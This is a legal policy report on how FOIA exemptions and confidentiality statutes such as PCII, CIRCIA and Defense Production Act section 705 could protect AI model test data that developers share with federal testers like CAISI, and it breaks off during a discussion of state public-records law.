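# Confidentiality statutes as models for protecting AI test data held by the US government

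## What AI test data the government holds and why developers withhold it

AI test data is the information that passes between a company and the government when a federal agency examines an AI model. It includes both the information the developer gives testers and the test results. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed in 2024 to let federal testers examine their models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements voluntarily in May 2026.

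Much of this information would be useful to a rival, a hacker or a plaintiff's lawyer, and the United States has no law written specifically to protect it. Developers rely on general trade secret rules and whatever terms they have negotiated. In other fields, Congress has addressed the same problem with confidentiality statutes, which protect a particular kind of information held by the government. Three plausible models for AI are the regimes that cover security information about critical infrastructure, reports of cyberattacks, and information that the President compels from industry. How well any of them would fit depends first on what AI test data is and what developers fear will happen to it.

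### What test data consists of

Testers need at least model access, the ability to send a model requests and read its replies. Developers can provide this through their own servers, without handing over the model. If the model is about to go on sale, this access is sensitive only until then. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, often gets access to more sensitive versions. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, developers frequently supply models with "reduced or removed safeguards". Testers can't measure what a model knows about nerve agents if it refuses every question about them. These versions remain sensitive even after the public model launches, because developers never intend to release them.

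Weights are the numbers that training produces, and in effect they are the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's help or permission, and can train away its safeguards. Because the developer cannot recall a stolen copy, weights are by far the most sensitive item on the list. In its announcements, NIST refers to access to models but doesn't say whether developers ever hand over the weights. However, the 2026 agreements provide for testing in classified environments, which probably requires installing a copy there, since a network sealed off from the internet cannot reach a developer's servers.

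Capability results record what a model managed to do, such as how many software flaws it found or how much it helped with a step in making a pathogen. Developers often publish headline scores, but they have reason to withhold the underlying detail, since the log of a successful run may contain a working attack on software that millions of people use. The test itself also needs protection. In *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Jessica Tillipman (2026) sharply criticizes secrecy in federal AI testing, yet she accepts that developers would game a benchmark almost at once if its prompts and scoring rules came out. The government writes much of this material, so a law that protects only what a company submits might not cover it.

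The test data also includes known safeguard failures, which are ways around a model's refusals and filters. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, the newsletter writer carvao lists tests of how to bypass safety systems among CAISI's reviews, along with red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points) and shared datasets and workflows. CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI found vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. A description of a failure is most dangerous before the patch, but some danger remains afterwards because the same trick may work on another model. The description also remains just as useful as evidence that the developer knew about the failure.

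Security arrangements are the developer's own defenses, such as where it stores the weights, which employees can reach them, and how it watches for theft. These change slowly, so a description can stay useful to a thief for years. Customer lists are mostly ordinary commercial secrets, but an attacker can also use the names of companies with early access to a powerful model to work out where else to look for it. Some of this information is not the developer's alone to share. After the June 2026 executive order on AI testing, the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, advised developers to consider whether their contracts with partners needed new terms restricting or authorizing participation.

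In a hypothetical case, a developer is a month from releasing a model, and its staff have found a way of phrasing requests that gets the model to write working attack code, which its safeguards should prevent. They have fixed only part of the problem. The developer writes CAISI a report on the safeguard failure, covering the method, its success rate, the unfinished fix and the names of two customers who already have the model. The developer does not have to give the government any of this in writing. It could send only the model and leave the testers to look for the failure, which they might not find.

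### CAISI and its agreements

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (August 29, 2024) announced separate memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each provided for the institute to have access to major new models before and after release. The institute would suggest safety improvements, working closely with its counterpart in the British government. NIST would not release the memorandums, and a spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

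The Trump administration turned the institute into CAISI and renegotiated the two agreements. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that remained unreleased. Under the announced terms, evaluators from across government may take part, and an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce regularly gives feedback. The announcement does not cover how long CAISI keeps what it receives or what happens when an outsider asks for it. Within a week, the Commerce Department had taken down its web page about the agreements, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

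On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. CAISI's name then changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). For simplicity, this report keeps the older name, which appears on the May 2026 agreements. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the unit's duties, which include leading unclassified evaluations and coordinating with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.

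### Executive Order 14409

The second channel is newer and runs through the security agencies. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order gives the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA), and Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework with developers. Commerce, acting through NIST, and several White House officials have only a consulting role. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give "the Federal Government" access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft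 allowed 90 days, according to Tillipman.

The order protects the data during those 30 days through one clause in section 3(b)(ii), which makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

The most notable topic on the order's list is "use", because it leaves room for a use restriction, a rule limiting what the government may do with information it lawfully holds. But the clause only instructs officials to arrange protections and creates none itself. The protections depend on the meaning of "appropriate", which the order does not define, and on the framework the officials later wrote, which the White House finalized in August 2026 but did not publish. The recipient is the federal government as a whole, and the clause names no agency as custodian.

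Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, so developers remain free not to participate. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, its agencies or its employees. This disclaimer is standard in executive orders, but here it means that a developer would have no claim under the order if an official passed the safeguard report to someone who should not have it. The developer might still have a claim under another law or under its agreement.

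The order also creates a second kind of recipient, a clearinghouse that the Treasury is to form with the NSA and CISA. It would collect and check software vulnerabilities in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would want the kind of flaws that models find during testing.

### Testing access as a condition of federal contracts

A voluntary arrangement gives the developer some bargaining power, since it can share less if it dislikes the terms. A May 2026 proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would take most of that power away. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), the group urged the administration to review developers as a whole rather than single models, because today's systems get their abilities from a combination of base models, surrounding software and computing power.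 Jody Godoy (2026) reported in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* that the central demand was to make passing the review a condition of eligibility for federal contracts. The rule would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. CAISI would lead on the requirements, and Congress would create a permanent office in the Commerce Department to enforce them.

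Something close to this may not require a new law. In Tillipman's account, Congress could make participation in testing a condition in procurement law, the executive branch could add the condition through acquisition rules and guidance, or an agency could write it into the criteria for a particular purchase. The condition can be a minimum that every bidder must meet or an advantage when the agency compares bids. She thinks an advantage is often more powerful at first, because companies adjust before anyone announces a mandate, and it can become a minimum later. The second route can be quick. K. Sophie Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, had issued AI contract terms for immediate use ahead of formal rulemaking. CAISI already works with GSA to support the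 evaluation of AI systems that federal agencies adopt, under an agreement described in NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*.

This makes confidentiality law more important, because a developer that needs federal business could no longer protect itself by withholding information. More officials might also see the test findings. Purchasing officials might want them before awarding a contract, and the advocacy group's plan would put an enforcement office in the same department as the testers. Contractors also certify that they meet their contract terms. Tillipman notes that a failure in the AI supply chain can make such a certification false and expose the contractor to suit under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A frank report to CAISI could then become evidence of what the developer knew when the certification was signed. Under some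 confidentiality statutes, protection depends on whether information was submitted voluntarily, and information submitted to win a contract may not qualify.

### Four fears

Developers do share some information with the government. CAISI could not have run 40 evaluations otherwise, and OpenAI promised within days of the June order to give the government early access to its covered models. It is much harder to establish what developers leave out, because information they never report leaves no record. The fears described below come largely from lawyers' advice and from what officials have done in related cases. They are good reasons for caution but weaker evidence of how much information developers have withheld.

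Public release is the most familiar worry. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone request records from a federal agency without giving a reason, and sue if the agency refuses. The agency must release the record unless one of nine exemptions applies. If an exemption covers only part of a record, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part. The exemptions that matter most for test data are Exemption 3, which covers information that another federal statute bars from release, and Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. FOIA does not cover a private company's own files, so requesters cannot use it to get the safeguard report while only the developer has it. Once CAISI has a copy, a rival or a journalist can request it.

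Officials have so far been reluctant to publish. NIST withheld the 2024 memorandums, and after the June order the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on its assessments. But this reluctance does not legally protect the test data. A court can order its release over an agency's objection, and the next administration may be more willing to publish.

A developer may worry more about what the government itself does with the report. CAISI is not a regulator, and according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. But other agencies have real powers. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its Mythos model and the public version, Fable. The local news site KQ2 attributes the move to concerns that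 there were ways around the models' guardrails, which is nearly the subject of the report in the example.

The episode does not show that officials used a company's test data against it. They had other sources, including Amazon, which had raised concerns about Anthropic's safety with the Treasury Secretary, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). But a developer's lawyer will still see that word of a safeguard failure can lead to an order to pull the product, and that CAISI belongs to the department that gave the order.

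Lawsuits raise a separate problem, because private parties can use the courts to seek the data. In discovery, the stage of a case at which each side can demand documents from the other, a plaintiff could seek the developer's report to CAISI to show that the developer knew of a weakness before someone exploited it. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that a subpoena might later reach the vulnerability data that companies had shared with the order's clearinghouse. A developer's internal files are open to discovery anyway, so the concern is weaker for documents that already exist. But the report to CAISI exists only because the government wanted it, and it gathers the failure, its frequency and the state of the repair in one place, in the developer's own words.

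Finally, the data may spread within the government through leaks or lawful sharing. Many people could already read it: CAISI's staff, evaluators from other agencies, the TRAINS Taskforce and the departments that run the new framework. Informal channels add more. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some readers may be outside government, because the order has officials and developers jointly choose which "trusted partners" get early access to a model, and a partner may also be a competitor. Ropes & Gray add that foreign developers may face objections from their home governments to giving models to an American signals intelligence agency.

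### The three regimes

A law that dealt only with FOIA would not address three of these fears. The existing confidentiality regimes go further, in different ways and for different kinds of submitters (companies that give information to the government).

After the September 11 attacks, Congress created the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program through the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. CISA runs the program, which is meant to persuade the owners of power grids, water systems and similar facilities to voluntarily tell the government about those facilities' weaknesses.

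The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires certain companies to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments to CISA, so that the government can spot an attack campaign early and warn other targets. Because reporting is mandatory, the law's protections serve to make the duty tolerable and the reports frank.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President compel information from industry and restricts its disclosure. It is the only one of the three statutes with a history in AI testing. The Biden administration planned to use the act to have developers report their safety tests to the government (Josh Boak, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, 2024). The plan relied on a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

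## What existing law already protects

A developer that sends CAISI its safeguard report today relies mostly on FOIA Exemption 4 to keep it confidential. A new statute is worth having only if it improves on that exemption and the few related laws. Together these already protect a good deal, though they protect documents the developer writes more than what CAISI discovers on its own.

### What counts as confidential

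Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, but courts read that term narrowly in FOIA cases. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, limits the term to secret and commercially valuable plans, formulas, processes or devices that a company uses to make its products, according to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption. Weights and training methods probably qualify. Capability test results probably don't, because the same court ruled in 2001 that how an airbag performs, unlike how a company makes it, is not a trade secret.

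Most test data therefore has to qualify as confidential business information. It must be commercial or financial, come from a "person" outside the federal government (companies count), and be "privileged or confidential". If a requester sues, the agency has to prove each point.

It is usually easy to show that information is commercial, because courts accept most things in which the submitter has a commercial interest, but there are exceptions. In 2021 a New York judge refused to treat details of Volkswagen's compliance program as commercial, while a Washington judge accepted a bank's compliance reports. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that information must be commercial in itself, and that commercial consequences from its release are not enough. It found that the government had not shown why some contractors' names met that standard. The safeguard report should qualify because it describes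 a flaw in a product that the developer is about to sell. The names of the developer's two early customers are less certain to qualify, though in 2015 a judge protected the identities of companies in a Homeland Security pilot program.

The most disputed term has been "confidential", which FOIA does not define. In *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), the D.C. Circuit held that business information was confidential only if its release would make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the submitter's competitive position. The court made an exception in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), on facts that resemble AI testing. A nuclear industry group had voluntarily given its safety reports to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could have demanded them, and an advocacy group asked for copies. The court ruled that volunteered information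 is confidential if the submitter would not customarily release it to the public, with no need to prove harm. It kept the 1974 test for information that the government required.

The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each grocery store took in food stamps each year. The Agriculture Department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 stores but withheld the amounts. After a two-day trial, a judge found the predictions of competitive harm speculative and ordered the amounts released. The Supreme Court reversed. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, the Court gave "confidential" its dictionary meaning of private or secret and saw no good reason to define it differently for volunteered and required information.

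The Court's holding covers information that the owner keeps private and gives to the government "under an assurance of privacy". The justices did not decide whether a company loses protection if the government made no such promise. Some Washington judges treat the lack of a promise as one factor among several, while other courts have assumed that a promise is required. The Justice Department says a promise can be implicit, for instance when an agency has long withheld similar records. But if an agency announces that it will publish what it receives, later submissions are not confidential. Developers with signed agreements presumably have an express promise, though NIST has not released the terms.

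Protection also depends on how the developer handles the information. Courts look at who inside the company can open a document, whether it is marked confidential, and whether the same facts are already public. A developer that describes a safeguard failure in a published safety report can't expect CAISI to withhold the same description.

### The return of a harm test

Three justices in *Argus Leader* wanted to keep a milder harm requirement. The Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), reports Justice Breyer's argument that information should be withheld only if its release would cause "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests. Otherwise, he thought, business and government could block scrutiny of their dealings whenever both preferred secrecy.

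He lost, but some courts now apply something close to his test under a different part of FOIA. Since 2016 an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. Federal trial judges in Washington and the appeals court in New York expect the agency to show harm to the submitter's business. One of the Washington judges conceded that this partly replaces the test the Supreme Court had just overruled. A California judge disagreed, reasoning that disclosure always destroys privacy, which is enough harm.

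Before launch, the developer in the example could easily show harm, because a rival could use the report to win over its customers. A year later, when the developer has patched the flaw and replaced the model, it may have little left to protect except its reputation, and judges have been unwilling to count embarrassment as a commercial matter. The method might still work on another company's model. That danger to other people is a good reason for secrecy, but Exemption 4 protects business information.

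### Findings the government makes itself

The requirement that information come from outside the government is a bigger problem, because CAISI generates its own test results, and these may reveal more than anything the developer wrote.

The closest precedent is *Consumers Union of US, Inc. v. Veterans Admin* (1969). In the 1960s the Veterans Administration (VA) tested hearing aids before deciding which to buy for veterans. Manufacturers supplied the samples, and the tests followed the methods of the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. The publisher of *Consumer Reports* asked for the results. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York held that Exemption 4 did not apply, because the VA had obtained only the hearing aids from outside, and government staff had produced the scores with government equipment. Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberation, did not protect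 the scores either, because they were facts, not advice.

The judge reached the same conclusion about the VA's formula for turning raw scores into a ranking, but he ordered the release of only the raw scores, using a general power to weigh the benefits and dangers of disclosure. The D.C. Circuit has since rejected the idea that judges have such a power under FOIA. A court in Washington that followed the judge's conclusion might therefore have to order the release of an AI benchmark's scoring rules as well as its scores, unless another exemption covered them.

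A developer could respond that the hearing-aid decision is old and comes from a trial court, so no other court has to follow it. The Justice Department's guide also lists cases that reached the opposite result. Agencies can withhold their own documents where these summarize or rework what a company told them. In 2004 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, protected inspectors' notes on the weight, color and sugar content of a company's raisins, a ruling that is hard to reconcile with the hearing-aid case. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., protected Federal Aviation Administration comments from which outsiders could have worked out an aircraft manufacturer's information, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed. But in 1999 another judge there ruled that a federal audit was the government's own analysis and fell outside the exemption.

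Exemption 4 should protect from disclosure any passages in CAISI's write-up that repeat the developer's account of how to get around the safeguards. Whether it also covers the model's score on CAISI's own cyber benchmark is unclear.

### From a request to a reverse-FOIA suit

If a journalist asks NIST for all records of safeguard failures in the developer's new model, the answer may take a long time. *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (Adam Marshall, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) reports that agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year and have their largest backlog ever. The delay helps the developer, which may fix the failures before anyone at NIST looks at the request.

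When staff do find the safeguard report and think they may have to release it, they must tell the developer. Executive Order 12600, which President Reagan issued in 1987, requires agencies to notify the submitters of confidential business information and let them object, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security* (2003). The developer should explain in a sworn statement how it guards the report and what it would lose if the report were released, because in 2021 a Washington judge refused to rely on companies' unsworn objections.

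If NIST accepts the objection, it withholds the report, perhaps releasing a few harmless passages, and the journalist can sue. The developer then depends on the government's lawyers, who may stop defending the case. In *Argus Leader*, the Agriculture Department lost at trial and decided not to appeal. The stores' figures stayed secret only because a grocers' trade group joined the case and appealed. The Supreme Court allowed the group's appeal because release would probably have cost its members money.

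If NIST rejects the objection, the developer can file a reverse-FOIA suit, which asks a judge to stop the release. Exemption 4 alone cannot support this suit, because it permits an agency to withhold information but does not require it to. The developer needs a law that forbids release, usually the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905). The act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose trade secrets or information about a company's processes, operations or style of work, among other things, unless some law authorizes the disclosure. The developer cannot prosecute anyone, but it can use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agencies, to ask a judge to set aside NIST's decision as unlawful.

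For decades, the D.C. Circuit held that the Trade Secrets Act reaches at least as far as Exemption 4, so an agency had to withhold whatever the exemption allowed it to withhold. *Argus Leader* then widened the exemption without addressing the act. If the act did not widen too, CAISI may now choose whether to withhold or release some information, and a reverse-FOIA suit to block its release would fail. The Ninth Circuit noticed the problem in 2022 and declined to resolve it. Whether the act widened also affects the harm test, which does not apply when another law prohibits release. The act would not protect information outside Exemption 4, such as the hearing-aid scores, because FOIA then counts as the law authorizing disclosure.

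### Cooperative research agreements

One statute, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, does cover findings the government makes itself. It lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), in which a laboratory and a company each contribute staff, equipment or other resources to a research project. Paragraph (c)(7), as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, has one rule for information the partner brings and another for information the research produces.

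The laboratory may not disclose confidential business information that it gets from its partner, and this bar has no time limit. The laboratory's director may also protect results for up to five years, including from FOIA, if they would have been confidential had the partner supplied them. This solves the hearing-aid problem, because protection no longer depends on whose staff ran the test. A 2021 amendment allows up to 30 years for information that needs longer to "reach commercialization", with nuclear technology as the example. Safeguard failures would fit this provision poorly because nobody plans to commercialize them.

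Under such an agreement, CAISI could not release the developer's safeguard report while it remained confidential. CAISI's own measurements of how often the method works would be safe for five years if the director chose to protect them. Five years is a long time for most facts about a particular model, but it may be too short for findings about how the developer stores its weights.

CAISI has used this statute. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced an agreement with a nonprofit that builds software for secure computing between organizations. *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (Collins, 2026) reported the agreement on March 30, about five weeks before CAISI announced its deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

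There is no public sign that the agreements with the big developers are also CRADAs. A spokesperson said in May 2026 that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which began as memorandums of understanding, now "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). For the three newer deals, NIST has used only the word "agreements". An agreement may qualify as a CRADA without the label, because the statute defines a CRADA by what the parties contribute and why, and joint testing of a model could meet that definition. But CAISI used the formal name for OpenMined and a different one for Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that it sees them as different instruments. A developer that wants the CRADA statute to apply should ask for its agreement to cite the statute by name.

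The definition also excludes procurement contracts. If the government made testing a condition of selling to it, a developer could not assume this protection would apply.

### Contract proposals and classified information

A separate law, 41 U.S.C. 4702, bars agencies from releasing under FOIA the proposals that companies submit in response to competitive solicitations. If bidders had to include test results in their proposals, the law would protect those results with no need to show that they were commercial or confidential. The protection ends for any part of a proposal that the agency incorporates into the resulting contract, and it does not cover what the company gives CAISI separately.

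Classification, which Exemption 1 covers, offers stronger protection but is less convenient. According to the Congressional Research Service, the executive order in force in 2003 let officials classify scientific and technological matters and system vulnerabilities if they related to national security and their release could reasonably be expected to damage it. The order that replaced it in 2009 kept similar categories. A working method for making a model write attack code might well qualify, and classification would then protect CAISI's own findings as fully as the developer's report.

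Officials decide whether to classify information, and a developer cannot require them to do so. Customer lists and ordinary commercial secrets would rarely meet the standard for classification. Only people with clearances can receive classified findings, and the engineers who have to fix a flaw may not be cleared. CAISI is also assigned to lead unclassified evaluations, so much of its work will stay outside the classification system.

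### The argument that no new law is needed

When Congress was debating the law behind PCII in 2002, groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center opposed it partly because they thought existing law was good enough. They relied on Exemption 4 and the cases applying it. With the other laws added, and with AI test data in place of infrastructure data, the argument goes like this:

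1. What developers fear to see published is confidential business information, and Exemption 4 already covers it.
2. The Trade Secrets Act forbids officials to release that information, and a developer gets notice and a day in court if they try.
3. Officials can classify whatever would endanger national security.
4. A new exemption would therefore protect little that is not already safe, while hiding records that the public can now obtain.

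I think the argument is mostly right about documents that a developer writes and keeps secret, and it is stronger now than it was in 2002.

When the groups defended the exemption, agencies still had to prove competitive harm to withhold information that companies were required to submit. *Argus Leader* has removed that burden. A developer that had a signed promise of confidentiality and carefully kept its safeguard report private would probably be able to keep it from the journalist.

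Industry replied in 2002 that companies needed more certainty, because agencies did not have to commit to confidentiality when they received information and considered the exemptions only after a request arrived. A developer has to decide whether to write a report without knowing if it will stay secret. A judge may decide that years later, based on evidence about the company's practices and the harm disclosure would cause it by then. In the food stamp case, seven years passed between the first court ruling and the last. A new statute could narrow such disputes, though requesters could still argue that a document fell outside it.

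Both sides were willing to accept a Senate bill that would have written the *Critical Mass* rule into law for volunteered infrastructure records, with no immunity from lawsuits. Public interest groups accepted it guardedly, and infrastructure owners called it a workable compromise, though they preferred the broader House version that Congress passed. Under *Argus Leader*, companies now have roughly the protection the Senate bill offered. The case for a new AI statute is therefore weak if the statute would only repeat that rule.

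The case for a new statute is stronger where existing laws don't protect test data. FOIA's Exemption 4 leaves CAISI's own findings exposed, although CAISI could reduce that problem without Congress by signing cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with developers. No similar workaround would keep regulators from using the data. These laws all restrict disclosure, so they don't stop an official from reading a safeguard report and then drafting an export control order without disclosing anything. FOIA's exemptions also don't protect the data from discovery, because they apply to public requests and don't create a privilege in other lawsuits.

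## Exemption 3: statutes that themselves bar public release

A developer that relies on Exemption 4 learns whether its safeguard report is confidential only after someone requests it. Under Exemption 3, Congress can decide this in advance by passing a law that bars release of a particular kind of record. The three model regimes all restrict disclosure, but Congress worded them differently, and the wording determines whether an agency can use them to refuse a FOIA request.

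### The test for a qualifying statute

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure. Under 5 U.S.C. 552(b)(3), that statute qualifies if it requires agencies to withhold the records "in such a manner as to leave no discretion on the issue". It also qualifies if it leaves officials some discretion but sets "particular criteria for withholding" or names "particular types of matters to be withheld". A statute enacted after the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009 must also specifically cite paragraph 552(b)(3).

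Congress added the limits on discretion to Exemption 3 in 1976, in response to the Supreme Court's decision in *FAA v. Robertson* (1975). Researchers had asked the Federal Aviation Administration for its analyses of how well airlines operated and maintained their planes. The airlines objected, and the agency refused the request under a law that let its administrator withhold information if release would hurt the objecting company and was not required in the public interest. The Court accepted that law as an Exemption 3 statute, but Congress thought it gave the administrator far too much discretion.

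The rewritten test excludes some laws that look like strong secrecy rules. The Trade Secrets Act makes disclosure a crime, but the D.C. Circuit held in 1987 that it is not an Exemption 3 statute, because it covers almost every kind of business information and permits disclosure whenever another law authorizes it.

The citation rule is meant to make exemptions easy to find. Its sponsors complained that lawmakers were slipping them into long bills where few people would notice. Courts have enforced the rule. In 2020 the federal appeals court in New York considered a 2012 spending provision that restricted the release of data on guns traced by the police. Congress plainly wanted to limit access to the data, but the court held that the provision did not qualify under Exemption 3 because it did not cite 552(b)(3).

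### Why it is stronger than Exemption 4

In an Exemption 3 case, a judge asks whether the statute qualifies and whether the record falls within it. If both are true, the agency can withhold the record without proving that the information is commercial, that the submitter kept it private, or that anyone promised confidentiality.

The requester's reasons make no difference either. Essex County, New Jersey, believed that the 1980 census had missed some of its residents, and it asked for the Census Bureau's address list to check. In *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that the Census Act gave the bureau no discretion to release the list, however useful it would have been to the county.

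The foreseeable-harm test, which has revived arguments about competitive damage under Exemption 4, does not apply to Exemption 3. When Congress added the test to FOIA in 2016, it stated that the test does not require agencies to disclose information exempt under paragraph (b)(3). This exclusion would help the developer most after the launch, when harm to its business becomes harder to show.

An Exemption 3 statute can also remove the choice that Exemption 4 leaves to the agency about whether to release the data. A statute that flatly forbids release binds every administration until Congress changes it, and it gives the developer a firmer basis for a reverse-FOIA suit to block disclosure.

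Finally, Exemption 3 does not require that information come from outside the government. Congress could cover CAISI's own measurements by naming them in a statute, as it did for the results of cooperative research. This would solve the problem of the hearing-aid scores, but copying the wording of the statutes behind PCII and CIRCIA might not be enough, because they mostly describe what companies submit.

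### PCII and CIRCIA

The PCII statute easily passes the test. Under 6 U.S.C. 673(a)(1)(A), qualifying infrastructure information "shall be exempt from disclosure under section 552" (FOIA), which leaves officials no discretion. The statute doesn't cite paragraph (b)(3), but it doesn't have to, because Congress passed it in 2002, before the citation rule took effect. An AI statute passed today with only the same wording would fail that rule.

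The protection covers "the identity of the submitting person or entity" as well as the information itself. This improves on Exemption 4, under which courts have disagreed about whether companies' names count as commercial information. It would let a developer report a weakness without the public learning that it had reported anything. However, the two early customers in the example did not submit the report, so their names would be protected only as part of its contents.

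CAISI's own findings would be harder to protect. The exemption applies to information that someone "voluntarily submitted", so it should cover any passage of a government analysis that repeats the developer's account, but the developer did not submit a success rate that CAISI measured itself. The statute also covers only infrastructure security information that meets its conditions, and a report on a chatbot's safeguards may not qualify.

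Because CIRCIA became law in 2022, it had to satisfy the citation rule. It does so in 6 U.S.C. 681e, which exempts reports from disclosure "under section 552(b)(3)". The exemption covers the incident and ransom payment reports that the law requires, as well as incident reports that companies send voluntarily, and protects them about as securely as Congress can.

CIRCIA would still do little for the developer's safeguard report, because it protects accounts of incidents and the report describes a weakness that nobody has yet exploited. A report that thieves had broken into the developer's network and copied the model's weights might qualify, but a test showing that the weights were easy to steal would not. A drafter could adapt CIRCIA's wording for AI test data without much difficulty, though the new law would have to replace "reports" with a much longer description.

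### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Section 705 is the weakest of the three against a FOIA request. Subsection (d) protects information that the President considers confidential or that the supplying company asks the government to treat as confidential. Officials may not publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Willful violations are a crime, but the subsection does not mention FOIA.

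The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, so its missing citation to Exemption 3 does not matter. But because the subsection lets the President release the information, it leaves some discretion and can qualify only if it sets particular criteria for withholding or names particular types of matter to be withheld. No court appears to have accepted it as an Exemption 3 statute, and the closest precedent is unfavorable.

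In *American Jewish Congress v. Kreps* (1978), the D.C. Circuit considered a nearly identical clause in the export control law of 1969. The American Jewish Congress wanted reports in which exporters had described requests to join the Arab boycott of Israel. The law protected information that officials deemed confidential or that the exporter asked them to keep confidential, unless the head of the agency found that withholding it was contrary to "the national interest". The court held that a statute meets the 1976 test only if it shows that Congress saw a danger in releasing particular data and gives officials a way to tell when that danger is present. The export law failed the test because its national interest standard did neither.

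The government could argue that section 705 differs from the export clause in *Kreps* because "national defense" is narrower than "national interest" and the subsection covers only information obtained under section 705. It could also cite *Lessner v. Department of Commerce* (1987), in which the Ninth Circuit accepted a later version of the export clause. That version still let the Commerce Secretary release information in the national interest, but Congress had by then directed its protection specifically at export license applications. Section 705 has no comparable focus, because the President can use it to demand almost any industrial information relevant to national defense. A court in Washington would probably follow *Kreps*.

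Section 721 of the same act, which governs reviews of foreign takeovers, makes the government's position harder to defend because it expressly exempts companies' filings from disclosure under FOIA. Congress added section 721 in 1988 without changing section 705. A requester would argue that Congress knew how to write an exemption into the Defense Production Act and did not write one into section 705.

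The government could still use Exemption 4 or classification to withhold documents that the President compelled a developer to hand over. But the developer would again have to prove that each document was commercial and private, and could no longer choose not to supply it.

### State public-records laws

FOIA applies only to federal agencies. States have their own public-records laws, so a document that is exempt from release under FOIA may still be public under state law if a state or local body holds a copy. Such bodies could receive test data if CISA warned a state's cyber office about a method of attack, or if a city-owned power company or a public university became one of the trusted partners with early access to a model.

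When PCII is "provided to a State or local government", the PCII statute (6 U.S.C. 673(a)(1)(E)) bars that government from releasing it under its own disclosure laws, or from otherwise sharing it without the submitter's written consent. A California case shows a limit of this protection.

In 2006 the California First Amendment Coalition asked Santa Clara County for its digital base map, a detailed record of land parcels and other features. The county refused, partly on security grounds, although it had sold copies to buyers who signed confidentiality agreements. It also submitted the map to the Department of Homeland Security, which accepted it as PCII. The county then argued that federal law barred it from giving the coalition a copy.

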